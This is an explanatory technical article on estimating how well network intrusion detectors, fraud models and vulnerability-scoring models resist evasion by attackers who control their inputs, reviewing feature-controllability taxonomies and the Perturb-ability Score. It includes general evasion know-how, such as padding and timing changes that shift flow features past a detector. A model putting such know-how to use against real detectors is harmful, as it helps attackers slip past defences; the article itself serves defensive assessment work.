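# Predicting how well deployed security classifiers resist attackers who control their inputs

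## What is being predicted, and for which systems

A security classifier is a program that separates harmful events from harmless ones. Other software first describes each event as a set of numbers, called features. The classifier then uses a rule learned from labeled past examples to turn those features into a score. An event that scores above a decision threshold raises an alarm or has its payment declined, and an event below it goes through. Some features describe the behavior of the people the classifier is meant to stop, so those people can change the features by changing what they do. A defender would like to know, before anyone tries, how often such changes would get a harmful event through.

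A flow-based network intrusion detector receives summaries of connections, called network flows, which hold the counts, sizes and timings of packets but no message content. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) trained four such detectors on a public collection of labelled traffic, with 82 features per flow, and set each detector's threshold so that about 1% of harmless flows would raise a false alarm. An attacker who sends packets more slowly changes several of these features at once.

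Payment fraud detection works in much the same way. Almeida, writing on the engineering blog of the digital bank Nubank, describes the usual steps: a customer acts, services turn the data into features such as location or past behaviour, a model returns a score, and a separate "decision layer" accepts or denies the purchase, often without human review. A thief using leaked card details goes through the same steps as the card's owner.

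Models that rank software vulnerabilities also belong to this group, although attacks don't pass through them. The best known is EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that someone will exploit a published vulnerability in the next 30 days. In GitHub's (2024) example, a score of 90.534% at the 95th percentile means a 90.534% chance of exploitation, higher than for 95% of other vulnerabilities. A security team that fixes every vulnerability above a chosen score is using the model as a classifier. According to Splunk's *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, the inputs to EPSS include vendor reports and material that researchers publish, so outsiders write part of its input.

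### Evasion, poisoning and the two spaces

Evasion means changing an input at the time of use so that a trained classifier gets it wrong. Poisoning means changing the data used to train or retrain the classifier. The US standards institute NIST lists them as separate classes of attack in its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). The distinction matters for prediction because evasion leaves the model unchanged, so a defender can study it in advance, while poisoning results in a different model. In practice the two can overlap. Almeida recommends frequent retraining on past attempts at manipulation, which helps if those attempts are labelled correctly, but an undetected fraudulent purchase may enter the training data labelled as honest. The estimates here concern evasion.

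In a feature-space evasion attack, the attacker directly edits the row of numbers given to the classifier. In a problem-space attack, the attacker edits the real thing (packets, a payment, a public post), and the defender's software computes a new row from it. Outside attackers can usually work only in problem space. elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS*, give padding and delay as typical edits. Extra bytes in a packet raise the length features, and pauses between packets raise the timing features.

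Much of the research nevertheless works in feature space, where an optimiser can search quickly. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) explains why an attack found this way may not correspond to any real object. If *z* is the real object and φ is the software that computes its features, the model receives the row *x* = φ(*z*). A feature-space attack searches for a change δ that puts *x* + δ on the harmless side of the threshold. To carry it out, the attacker needs a changed object *z′* with φ(*z′*) = *x* + δ, but φ generally has no inverse, because several objects can produce the same row and some rows come from no object.

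A flow that carries 2,000 bytes in 4 seconds has a rate of 500 bytes per second. An optimiser may raise the duration to 8 seconds and leave the other two values unchanged, but no real flow can have that combination. If the attacker stretches the same 2,000 bytes over 8 seconds, the rate falls to 250 bytes per second, which may push the score back up. Pierazzi and colleagues use the term "side-effect features" for values like this rate, which change because the real object has to remain valid. If η denotes these extra changes, the model receives *x* + δ + η. The attacker does not choose the direction of η, so it can help or hurt the attack. elShehaby and Matrawy, who prefer the term "collateral damage", give an example in which lengthening the longest gap between a client's packets also changes the flow's duration, its packets per second, and the total and mean of the gaps.

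Impossible rows are common in published experiments. Zaro checked eight arithmetic identities, such as bytes per second equals bytes divided by duration. They held for every unaltered test flow, but 74% to 93% of the altered rows broke an identity that involved a changed feature. Zaro then repeated the attacks, recomputing the dependent values after every step, and the results barely changed: the weakest model's detection rate went from 18.7% to 20.7%, within noise. So the broken arithmetic was not why the attacks worked. These identities are easier to satisfy than the other constraints on real traffic, however, and Zaro grants that even a repaired row may not correspond to any possible packet sequence.

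Pierazzi and colleagues name four things that an attacker has to settle before a changed object counts as a real attack:

1. Which edits are available. An attacker may be able to add bytes to a packet but not remove any.
2. What the object must still do. elShehaby and Matrawy give a failing example: huge delays between packets may disguise a denial-of-service attack, which works by flooding its target, but they also end the flood.
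3. Whether the object looks plausible to a person who inspects it.
4. Whether the change survives ordinary processing that involves no machine learning, such as a filter or a tool that strips unused code.

They also prove two results relevant to prediction. A problem-space attack exists only if a feature-space attack exists under the corresponding limits. The converse holds only if the attacker knows, for every permitted change to the row, a valid edit that produces exactly that change. That condition roughly holds for images, where each pixel can be set separately, but rarely for traffic or software. If a complete search of feature space finds no evasion, the defender can therefore rule out real evasion too, provided the limits were drawn correctly. If the search does find an attack, it may or may not work on real objects. An attack with the widest possible margin can only keep or lose margin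 when applied to a real object, while one that barely crosses the threshold could end up on either side.

*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) acknowledges this limit. It describes its attacker model as a feature-space stress test and does not claim that an edited packet trace could produce every row. Attacks on real packets also have a limit. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that none of the existing ones had been evaluated for whether the altered traffic still did its harm.

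### Counting success and stating the task

The quantity to predict is the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified inputs that become misclassified after the attack. Suppose a detector flags 900 of 1,000 attack flows. The attacker then alters all the flows, and 180 of those 900 pass. The attack success rate is 180/900, or 20%. The 100 flows that the detector missed from the start do not count, since they needed no alteration to pass.

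Published figures do not always use this denominator. elShehaby and Matrawy count the same successes but divide by all attempts, which gives 18% here. The difference grows as the detector gets worse. If a detector flags only 500 of the 1,000 flows and then loses 100 of those to evasion, the success rate is 20% on the first definition and 10% on the second. Which inputs are counted matters at least as much. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026) uses the first definition but includes harmless flows in its main figure. On the HIKARI-2021 dataset, the average success rate against language models is 0.31 with harmless flows included and 0.57 for attack flows alone. Even the 0.57 would count as a success a flow that the model moved from one attack class to another, though an operator would presumably still be alerted to it.

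A surrogate is a model the attacker trains as a stand-in for the target. A transfer attack is one the attacker builds on the surrogate and then uses against the target.

The defender estimates the attack success rate before anyone runs an attack, using three inputs: the trained model with its threshold, a list of features and how each is computed from the real object, and a description of the attacker. This description covers which parts of the real object the attacker can edit and by how much, what has to keep working afterwards, and what the attacker knows about the model or can learn by querying it. Scores for single features, such as elShehaby and Matrawy's Perturb-ability Score (a number from 0 to 1 for how easily an attacker can change a network-flow feature), are one part of the estimate.

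The same model's resistance can vary widely with the attacker's knowledge. Zaro attacked a small convolutional neural network, using the same limit on the size of the changes each time. The network detected 75.8% of the flows when the attacker developed the attack on a surrogate model, 22.0% when the attacker could compute directly on the network, and 18.7% when the attacker could query its scores. An estimate of this network's resistance would be close to meaningless without a specified attacker.

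Attack success is also a poor guide to how well a classifier detects new kinds of attack. In Zaro's experiments, a transformer (the neural network design behind language models) kept detecting at least 94.6% of known attacks under every moderate change, but it caught on average only 22.8% of the flows from an attack family missing from its training data. The prediction concerns altered versions of attacks that the classifier already catches.

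### Why test accuracy does not give the answer

Ordinary test data come from people who were not reacting to the classifier being tested. Accuracy on such data is the share of cases that fall on the correct side of the threshold. It does not measure how close those cases are to the threshold or whether an attacker could move them across it.

Zaro's four detectors perform almost identically on unaltered traffic. Two are ensembles of decision trees (random forest and XGBoost) and two are neural networks. The attacker could change 42 of the 82 features and query the model's score after each change.

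| Detector | Attack flows detected, unaltered | After moderate changes | After large changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 66.7% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 90.9% | 18.7% |

Moderate changes at most roughly double a typical feature. Large ones multiply it by about five, and Zaro regards them as a stress test rather than a realistic attacker, so the last column should not be read as a forecast of losses in the field. It does show that four models with the same test result can have very different weaknesses. The first column is also too favorable, because flows from one attack session could appear in both the training and the test data. When Zaro trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic, the convolutional network's detection of unaltered attacks fell to 96.2%.

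Li's results support the same conclusion for a weaker attacker, who never queries the target. Four language models each had an F1 score of 0.99 on HIKARI-2021 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is the best score), yet attack success rates against them were between 0.29 and 0.46. Li's attacks did not keep the features arithmetically consistent or check that the altered traffic could still carry out its attack, so attacks using real traffic might well succeed less often.

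### Controllability, reliance and distance

Test accuracy leaves out three properties. Controllability is how far an attacker can change a feature's value while still achieving the attack's purpose. An attacker can change a packet's destination address, but its controllability is low because, as elShehaby and Matrawy note, the packet then no longer reaches the victim. Reliance is how much the model's output depends on a feature. Distance from the threshold is how far the score in a single case would have to move before the decision flips.

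A made-up detector shows how they combine. It adds 0.6 times the volume of the server's replies, 0.3 times the regularity of the client's timing and 0.1 times the client's packet size, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and raises an alarm above 0.5. The attacker can reduce timing regularity and packet size to zero but cannot change the server's replies. One attack flow has the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and scores 0.83. Another has 0.7, 0.8 and 0.5, and scores 0.71. The attacker can lower either score by at most 0.29, with 0.24 from timing and 0.05 from packet size. This brings the first flow down to 0.54, which still raises an alarm, and the second to 0.42, which does not.

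The attacker fully controls packet size here, but changing it barely helps them. The server's replies account for most of the score, but the attacker can't change them. A list of controllable features would have ranked timing and packet size equally, and a list of important features would have put the replies first. Neither list could have distinguished the two flows, because they differ only in their distance from the threshold.

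Real models are seldom simple sums, so how much a model relies on a feature can depend on the feature's value. Almeida asks practitioners to find out separately which features matter most, which ones users can exploit, and in what direction and at which values each one moves the score. In his example, a model of heart-disease risk begins to weigh age heavily at around 54. If an insurer paid benefits to people at high risk and let them report their own age, lying would raise their scores mostly when they claimed to be older than that. An importance ranking averaged over the whole training set would not show this threshold.

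Distance can sometimes be bounded without running an attack. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) computes a certified radius for the features that an attacker can set precisely. Any change to those features smaller than the radius will not flip the decision. The bound is conservative because it lets each feature change independently, whereas in real traffic they change together. It does not cover features that an attacker can influence only through sustained behaviour, such as timing statistics.

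Separating the properties may also explain Zaro's most surprising result, that the tree ensembles were nearly immune to evasion. Even under the large changes, an exact search proved that no permitted change could evade the random forest for at least 98.8% of flows, or XGBoost for at least 99.3%. Zaro suggests that many of the trees' decisions rest on the server's replies and on protocol flags, which the attacker in this experiment could not change. That would be a case of high reliance on features with low controllability, but Zaro has not tested this explanation.

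## Sort the features by who can change them

Before running any attack, Zaro listed 42 of the 82 features as ones the attacker could change. Every estimate of resistance depends on a list like this. The classifier looks safer than it is if the list leaves out a feature that attackers can change, and weaker than it is if the list includes one they can't.

### Tracing a feature to its source

An assessor can build the list by answering three questions about each feature. Who produces the raw data? Who computes the value, and from which part of the data? If the attacker changes the value, does the attack still achieve its purpose?

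The raw data behind a network flow come from the client, the server and the network between them. The client decides how much it sends and when, and the server decides how much it sends back. The round-trip time depends mostly on the network and the server. An attacker who runs only the client has strong control over what the client sends and less, or none, over the rest.

The second question matters because software can compute several features from the same packets. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* uses packet timing as its example. The client alone determines the gaps between its own packets. If the software measures the gaps between packets in both directions, the result also depends on the server's timing, so the attacker can shift the average but not set it precisely. Other features count recent connections to the same service. A single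 connection barely changes such a count, so the attacker has to behave differently over many connections.

The third question can be hard to answer. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) acknowledges that when an attacker is only gathering information about a network, it is difficult to know whether the information they get is useful. The answer also varies between attacks. Long pauses ruin a flood but usually don't stop someone from guessing passwords. The assessor therefore needs a separate list for each kind of attack, or at least a note beside every feature where the answer varies.

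The same questions apply to card payments. A thief with stolen card details chooses the amount and the shop. The shop's systems supply its business category, and the bank computes the account's usual spending from records that the thief can add to but not erase. Lowering the amount defeats the thief's purpose if ten small purchases are worth less to the thief than one large one.

### Direct, indirect and uncontrollable features

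Li turns the tracing into a three-way division. If a classifier reads *d* features, numbered 1 to *d*, each number goes into exactly one of three sets:

- Directly controllable features depend solely on what the attacker's own endpoint does. Examples are the bytes and packets it sends, and the TCP flags it sets (markers in a packet header that open, close and manage a connection).
- Indirectly controllable features are statistics over several flows, such as connection rates, which the attacker can influence by behaving differently for a sustained period.
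- Uncontrollable features depend on the remote endpoint, the network or the monitoring system. Examples are the bytes the server returns and round-trip delays.

The definition assumes an attacker who controls the source endpoint of the flow and nothing else. Li applied it to five public collections of labelled traffic:

| Dataset | Features | Direct | Indirect | Uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
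| NSL-KDD | 41 | 20 | 9 | 12 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 41 | 15 | 11 | 15 |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 25 | 14 | 7 | 4 |
| RT-IoT2022 | 83 | 27 | 32 | 24 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 82 | 25 | 32 | 25 |

The share of direct features runs from 30% for HIKARI-2021 to 56% for CIC-IDS-2018, but Li warns that these figures alone do not show where classifiers are more vulnerable. They depend heavily on how researchers prepare the features. Li cut CIC-IDS-2018 from 79 features to 25, partly by removing highly correlated pairs, but kept all 82 for HIKARI-2021. Ten of HIKARI-2021's 25 direct features are the minimum, maximum, total, average and standard deviation of the client's payload sizes and of the gaps between its packets. An attacker who pads some packets can change several of these features at once.

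Li also departs from the definition of the indirect group, which is meant to hold statistics over several flows. For RT-IoT2022 and HIKARI-2021, Li's indirect group includes packet gaps and active periods within a single flow. In practice, Li sorts features by direction, as the paper's limitations state: client-side features are generally direct, features that combine both directions are indirect, and server-side features are uncontrollable. This rule is quick to apply because the software that produced these datasets already names many columns by direction. But a client that waits ten seconds before its next packet can immediately raise the longest gap in that flow, without any sustained change in behaviour.

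Li's attacks reduce the three groups to two. Features are scaled so that the training data run from 0 to 1, and each direct feature *j* may move by at most a budget ε, so |*x′ⱼ* − *xⱼ*| ≤ ε. Every other feature keeps its original value. Freezing the indirect features leaves out attackers who would make the effort to shift them, which makes the classifier look safer. It also allows impossible rows, in which the client's packets slow down but the gaps between packets in the whole flow stay the same.

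*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, also by Li, tries to find such dependent features automatically. The procedure randomly changes the direct features of sample flows, then recomputes totals, rates and other dependent values. It labels any other feature that changes a descendant, meaning that the attacker can change it through the direct ones. For RT-IoT2022, this left five features: the flow's duration and the server's packet count, payload total, push-flag count and initial window size (how much data it will accept at the start). Li then trained language models on these five alone. None of 180 attack attempts altered the models' input, but accuracy on unaltered traffic was 7 to 14 percentage points lower than with all the features.

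The procedure probably should not have kept flow duration. The paper's introduction lists durations among the directly controllable features, and a client can make a flow last longer by delaying its last packet. The procedure finds only the dependencies that its recomputing code contains. The 180 attempts went through the same code, so they could not have exposed a missing dependency. Keeping the server's packet count is doubtful too, since a TCP server acknowledges what it receives, and so usually sends more packets when the client does. An assessor could check both features by sending real traffic with one thing changed and comparing the resulting rows.

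### Knowledge and leverage in the FAIL model

Li's division covers what an attacker can change. An older scheme also covers what the attacker knows. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, describe an attacker along four dimensions, whose initials give the FAIL model its name:

- **Features:** the subset of features that the attacker knows, which they call readable.
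- **Algorithms:** the learning algorithm that the attacker uses to prepare the attack, which may differ from the target's.
- **Instances:** the labelled training examples available to the attacker.
- **Leverage:** the subset of features that the attacker can modify, which they call writable.

They proposed it because earlier studies used the same labels for different attackers. For example, a "black-box" attacker knew the full set of features in one study but only the raw data in another.

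Knowing that a detector uses a feature is different from being able to change it. A client may know that a detector counts the bytes in the server's reply but have no way to set that number. An attacker can also change a secret feature indirectly, perhaps without knowing that it exists. Suciu and colleagues give the example of commercial malware detectors, which combine known features, such as a program's system calls, with undisclosed ones, such as reputation scores. Secrecy makes it harder for the attacker to know which way to change a feature, so an assessor should record secrecy separately and leave the feature on the list.

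In the FAIL model, leverage covers which features the attacker can modify and what side effects the modifications have. An attacker may be unable to modify a feature because someone else generates the data, as when a model predicts exploitation from several vulnerability databases, or because the change would ruin the object itself. Modifying one feature can also change another. For example, an attacker who posts tweets to shift the frequency of certain words also raises the tweet count. Features that the attacker can't modify may cancel out the effect of the changes, in which case the attacker has to change more features.

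Leverage classifies each feature as either writable or not, so Li's indirect features would have to go in one of those two groups. The other three dimensions are useful for comparing published lists because they show how different the assumed attackers are. Li's attacker knows every feature and trains a surrogate on the same data as the target. elShehaby and Matrawy assume an attacker who doesn't know which features the detector uses but may know the algorithm.

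### Four features and three attackers

The two lists disagree on some basic fields. Li counts the protocol in RT-IoT2022 and the originating port in HIKARI-2021 as directly controllable. The fuller list in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* adds the protocol and destination port in CIC-IDS-2018. elShehaby and Matrawy give every protocol, address and port field a Perturb-ability Score of zero, because they say changing it would break the attack or the connection. They scored an improved version of CIC-IDS-2018, so the disagreement is about largely the same traffic.

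Much of the conflict comes from the third tracing question, whether the attack still works after the change. Li asks who determines the value, and a client does write the protocol and port numbers into its own packets. elShehaby and Matrawy also ask the third question, which Li acknowledges not enforcing. The rest of the conflict depends on who the attacker is. An outside client attacks someone else's server. A compromised host is a machine inside the defended network running the attacker's code, and it may also connect to other people's servers. An attacker who controls both ends of the connection might have malware on an infected machine that reports to the attacker's own server.

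| Feature | Outside client | Compromised host | Both ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source port | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| Destination port | Usually uncontrollable | Usually uncontrollable | Direct |
| Bytes sent | Direct, above a minimum | Direct, above a minimum | Direct, above a minimum |
| Bytes received | Partly, through requests | Partly, through requests | Direct, above a minimum |

The operating system normally picks a free source port for each new connection, but a program can request a particular one, and the server replies to whichever port the connection came from. Changing the port partway through would break the connection, but an attacker can choose it beforehand, so Li's label is right for all three attackers and a score of zero looks wrong. The exception is a network where a router rewrites source ports before the traffic reaches the detector, because the router then sets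 the value that the detector records.

elShehaby and Matrawy are right about the destination port for most attacks by an outside client. Someone exploiting a web server has to use a port on which that server listens. A flood that only needs to fill the victim's connection is an exception, because it could go to almost any port. A compromised host faces the same limit as the outside client when it attacks a neighbouring machine or uploads stolen files to a public storage service. An attacker who controls both ends of the connection can have the receiving server listen on the usual web port instead of a conspicuous one. The protocol is limited in the same way, since an attacker can't reach a TCP-only service over UDP but can use either protocol when controlling both ends. Li's direct label for these two fields therefore suits an attacker who controls both ends better than the source-only attacker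 in Li's definition.

All three attackers can send extra bytes, but none can send fewer than the attack needs. An exploit must include its payload, and a thief must move the stolen data. Compression lowers the minimum, and splitting the data over several connections lowers it for each flow but raises the number of flows. Li's budget treats a decrease like an increase of the same size. A useful inventory would record the permitted direction and the minimum beside the label.

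Bytes received is the hardest of the four to label. Li calls it uncontrollable because the server decides what to send, but a client can increase it by requesting a large file. elShehaby and Matrawy account for this kind of influence by treating a server-side feature as open to the attacker if it correlates closely with one client-side feature, partly open if it correlates with several, and closed if it correlates with none. How much control the attacker has also depends on the attack. A password guesser gets much the same short refusal each time, whereas someone copying files can choose which ones to request.

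If the compromised host is a server, the attacker instead controls the replies, which the flow record counts as bytes received by the client, and whoever connected controls the bytes sent. An attacker who controls both ends can pad traffic in either direction. Zaro suggests that tree-based detectors resist evasion because they rely on the server's replies. Even if that is correct, it would offer little protection against malware that talks to its own server.

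### Recording disagreement between assessors

Li says that the sorting "requires domain judgment" and names duration as a feature whose label can vary between deployments. The published lists support this. Zaro's 42 changeable features include flow duration, packet gaps across the whole flow, and active and idle times, but Li puts flow-wide gaps and active times in the indirect group and freezes them. Li also lets the attacker set the protocol, TCP flags and the client's initial window size, none of which are among Zaro's 42.

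TCP flags show why both positions can seem reasonable. A sender can usually add a push flag without harm, but other flags open, close or abort the connection. The direct list for HIKARI-2021 has only the push and urgent flags, while the one for CIC-IDS-2018 also includes the flags that open, close and abort connections. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* calls flags hard to change because they take only two values. Having only two values limits how much a change can achieve, but it doesn't affect who can make the change.

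Naming the attacker first would remove some of these disputes. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) offers a risk questionnaire that a system's operators complete for one chosen attacker, such as an employee, a customer or an outsider. One item is a rating, from 0 to 1, of how easily that attacker can manipulate the model's inputs. The questionnaire rates the system as a whole, so it can't replace a feature list. Shapira and colleagues tried the method on six real systems, and three experts rated the resulting risk rankings 9 out of 10 on average for accuracy. However, the experts discussed each system and completed one form together, so the score doesn't show how much they would have differed alone.

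To measure disagreement, two assessors should work separately from the same description of the attacker and compare their lists before discussing them. Suppose they sort 40 features and give 29 the same label: 14 direct, 6 indirect and 9 uncontrollable. Their raw agreement is 72.5%, but some of it would occur even if they had assigned labels at random. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

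κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

*pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. If the first assessor used the three labels 18, 10 and 12 times and the second used them 16, 10 and 14 times, then *pₑ* = (18×16 + 10×10 + 12×14) / 40² ≈ 0.35, and κ ≈ 0.58. κ is 1 when the assessors agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

The assessors should also write down a reason for each label, since the way to handle a disagreement depends on its cause. If they disagree about whether a router rewrites the source port, they can check the network. If one was thinking of an outside client and the other of malware with its own server, the feature needs two entries. If they disagree about whether a slower attack would still be worthwhile for the attacker, there may be nothing to check, and the inventory should keep both labels.

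The defender can then run the estimate twice, once with the 14 features that both assessors call direct and once with the 20 that at least one assessor calls direct. If the results are close, the dispute hardly matters. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* reports an experiment that made randomly chosen sets of 41 features unavailable to an attacker. The attack success rate did not begin to decline until the attacker controlled only about 12 features, and it was still slightly below 50% with five. If the same pattern holds, a dispute over whether the attacker controls 14 features or 20 would change the estimate little, while a dispute over 2 or 8 could change it a lot. The pattern may not carry over, because the experiment edited feature rows and chose the features at random, and the features that assessors dispute are not a random selection.

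## Score each feature for ease of manipulation

The label "directly controllable" covers both a packet length that the client can set to thousands of values and a flag that is either on or off. elShehaby and Matrawy's Perturb-ability Score (PS) replaces the label with a number from 0 to 1 for each feature. A score of 0 means changing the feature in real traffic is extremely hard or would ruin the attack, and 1 means the attacker can change it freely. The score doesn't depend on a trained model or on how the attacker searches for evasions, so a defender can compute it while still choosing features.

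### Five fields and a geometric mean

The score combines five fields. Below, *V* is the number of values a feature can take, and *C* is the number of other features it closely correlates with.

| Field | Value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| PS₁: critical identifiers | 0 if the feature identifies the connection (IP address, destination port, protocol), or if changing it would break the traffic or the attack; otherwise 1 | 0 or 1 |
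| PS₂: possible values | 0 if *V* = 1; 0.5 + 0.5 × (*V* − 2)/253 if *V* is 2 to 255; 1 if *V* is above 255 | 0, or 0.5 to 1 |
| PS₃: correlated features | 1 − 0.05 × min(*C*, 10) | 0.5 to 1 |
| PS₄: attacker access | 1 for a client-side feature of a single flow; for a server-side or multi-flow feature, 1 if it closely correlates with one client-side feature, 0.5 if with several, 0 if with none | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
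| PS₅: dependence on the whole flow | 0.5 if changing the feature means altering the entire flow, as with a mean or standard deviation; otherwise 1 | 0.5 or 1 |

The limit of 255 in PS₂ comes from image recognition, where a pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 255. An attacker who alters an image has to keep the changes too small for a person to notice, so the number of available values hardly matters. Attackers on a network don't have to hide their changes from a human viewer. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that they can make much larger changes, and often need to, because small ones have little effect. A feature with only a few values may not allow a large enough change in the right direction.

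PS₃ reflects conflicts between features. To exploit a model's weaknesses, an attacker might need to raise a flow's duration while lowering the gaps between packets in both directions, which no real flow can do. Each correlated feature adds another possible conflict. Because elShehaby and Matrawy found at most ten correlated features for any one feature, they set the limit at ten. They kept PS₃ from falling below 0.5 because an attacker with exceptional knowledge of the model might find a way around the conflicts.

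The total is the geometric mean of the five fields:

PS = (PS₁ × PS₂ × PS₃ × PS₄ × PS₅)^(1/5)

A single zero therefore makes the total zero. If a destination address scored 0 for PS₁ and 1 for everything else, an ordinary average would give it 0.8 and place it among the easier features to manipulate. The different ranges also act as weights, because the identifier and access fields can reduce a feature's total to zero, while the correlation and whole-flow fields can only lower it.

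### Three scores and the resulting classes

Three invented features show how the scale behaves. Each has more than 255 possible values and describes only the client's packets.

| Feature | Fields at 0.5 | Product | PS | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest gap, no correlated features | None | 1 | 1 | High |
| Average gap, no correlated features | PS₅ | 0.5 | 0.871 | High |
| Average gap, ten correlated features | PS₃ and PS₅ | 0.25 | 0.758 | Medium |

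elShehaby and Matrawy call a feature high if it scores at least 0.87, low if it scores exactly 0, and medium if it falls in between. They chose 0.87 so that a feature with two fields at 0.5 could not be high. The second feature in the table clears the cut-off by less than 0.001.

Most of the scale's lower half is empty. Unless a zero vetoes the feature, the lowest score it can get is 0.574, which occurs when PS₂, PS₃, PS₄ and PS₅ are all 0.5. A score of 0.6 is close to that minimum, so reading it as "somewhat easy to change" would be a mistake.

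In the paper's June 2025 version, 25 of the 47 features in UNSW-NB15 are in the low class, 4 in the medium class and 18 in the high class. For the 88 features in the improved CIC-IDS-2018 (CSE-CIC-IDS2018), the counts are 38, 19 and 31. Another version of the paper has 26 UNSW-NB15 features in the low class and 17 in the high class, so even the scheme's designers have moved at least one feature between those two classes.

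In UNSW-NB15, the destination address and type of service are in the low class, and the flow's duration and start time are in the high class. In CIC-IDS-2018, bytes per second is in the medium class. The class counts don't show how many separate changes an attacker can make, because padding one packet changes several features.

### Cut-offs without attack data

elShehaby and Matrawy did not fit the 255, the 10 or the 0.87 to the results of attacks. They concede that the first two may look arbitrary and say that they based them on their datasets and on knowledge of the field. Their answer is that none of these numbers is "set in stone": engineers and domain experts can, and often should, calibrate them before deployment. That is reasonable advice, but it leaves open what to calibrate them against. A team could change real traffic, record how far each feature moves before the attack stops working,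 and set the cut-offs to match. Without measurements of that kind, calibration would only replace one judgment with another.

Oddly, correlation alone can never take a feature out of the high class, because the cut-off is too low. A maximum with ten or more correlated features and no other deductions scores 0.871 and remains high. The June 2025 version uses a correlation field that falls faster but never quite reaches 0.5. With three correlated features, the total is 0.891, compared with 0.968 under the linear formula above, and the feature is high either way. If the feature is a mean, however, a single correlated feature is enough to make it medium, with a score of 0.862 under the linear formula.

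Counting correlated features also makes redundant columns look harder to manipulate. The CIC-IDS-2018 features include both the average size of the client's packets and the client's average segment size, which the paper defines almost identically. If they correlate closely, each lowers the other's score. Deleting one column would then make the other look easier to manipulate, although nothing about the attacker had changed.

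PS₅ is open to a similar objection. If a client sends ten packets and pads one of them by 500 bytes, the total rises by 500 bytes and the average by 50. One edit changes both features, but the average gets a whole-flow penalty, while the condition as written doesn't obviously apply to the total. The penalty makes more sense when an attacker wants to move the average a long way, because packets have a maximum size and a large shift may require padding many of them.

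How much these objections matter depends on how the defender uses the score. elShehaby and Matrawy use it to drop or mask features, and in the strictest form of that defence they keep only features in the low class. In that case it matters only whether the score is zero, and PS₃ and PS₅ can't make it zero. A defender who ranks the remaining features, or keeps the medium ones as well, relies on every cut-off in the scheme.

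### Correlation in a dataset and constraints on traffic

elShehaby and Matrawy measure correlation with Pearson's coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two columns follow a straight line. They calculate it across the records of a dataset. A physical constraint, by contrast, applies within each flow, and either of the two can exist without the other.

Four invented flows show a constraint that the coefficient misses:

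| Bytes | Duration (seconds) | Bytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 4,000 | 8 | 500 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 1,000 |

Bytes and duration completely determine the rate, but the rate's correlation with bytes is exactly 0 and with duration only −0.47. The number of strong correlations counted for the rate could easily be zero. PS₃ would then be 1, the value for a feature that the attacker can change independently of the others.

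Two features may correlate only because of how the data was collected, so assuming that an attacker can't change one without the other can be a mistake. If every large upload in a dataset came from a slow machine, bytes and duration would correlate strongly, but an attacker with a faster machine could send as many bytes in less time.

Measures that detect non-linear relationships solve part of the problem. *Shapes are not enough* (2026), a study of attacks on classifiers in particle physics, replaced Pearson's coefficient with one such measure, distance correlation. Successful attacks were harder to find when they had to preserve distance correlation, but this requirement took so much computing that the study used only 2,500 altered events for training and 1,000 for testing. Distance correlation would probably detect more of the dependence in the table, but it too describes a collection of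 records and can't show that an attacker is unable to break the pattern.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* describes attacks on an intrusion detector that edited feature rows, and it measured separately how Pearson correlations changed across records and whether the features within each flow remained consistent. The success rate and the change in correlation did not follow the same pattern. At the largest permitted changes, almost all successful evasions that altered traffic volume, alone or with other features, broke at least one of the tested relationships. No record in comparison data computed from packets broke any. In Zaro's check of arithmetic identities, even changes limited to 0.05 per feature left 74% to 81% of the altered flows inconsistent.

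Like Zaro and Li, a defender can instead write the constraints as formulas and recalculate the dependent features after every change, so that the altered row reflects the dependence between features. The attack in *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) does this for CIC-IDS-2018 and also keeps each modified value within a valid range.

PS₃ counts every correlated feature as an obstacle, although correlations can also help the attacker. If a model associates a longer average gap, total gap and duration with harmless traffic, one delay shifts all three in the attacker's favor. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that correlated features would seriously challenge attackers who don't know the model's features and can't query it. That seems right for an attacker aiming for specific feature values, but less convincing for one who slows the traffic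 down and sees whether it gets through.

Correlation matters most in PS₄, where it can decide whether a feature scores zero. For example, a server-side feature with no deductions in PS₁, PS₂ or PS₅ scores 0 if it correlates with no other feature. If its only correlation is with one client-side feature, PS₄ rises to 1 and PS₃ drops to 0.95, for a total of 0.990. With two such correlations, the total is 0.852. One coefficient that passes the threshold for "close" therefore moves the feature almost from one end of the scale to the other, and a second lowers it to medium.

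elShehaby and Matrawy's reason for the last step is that a feature tied to several others is harder to steer. The attacker might equally have gained a second way to influence it. Which traffic the dataset contains matters too. The size of a server's replies may follow the size of the client's requests in one collection and not in another, even if the attacker has the same influence over the server in both. A zero that rests on missing correlation therefore needs checking with real requests before anyone treats the feature as safe.

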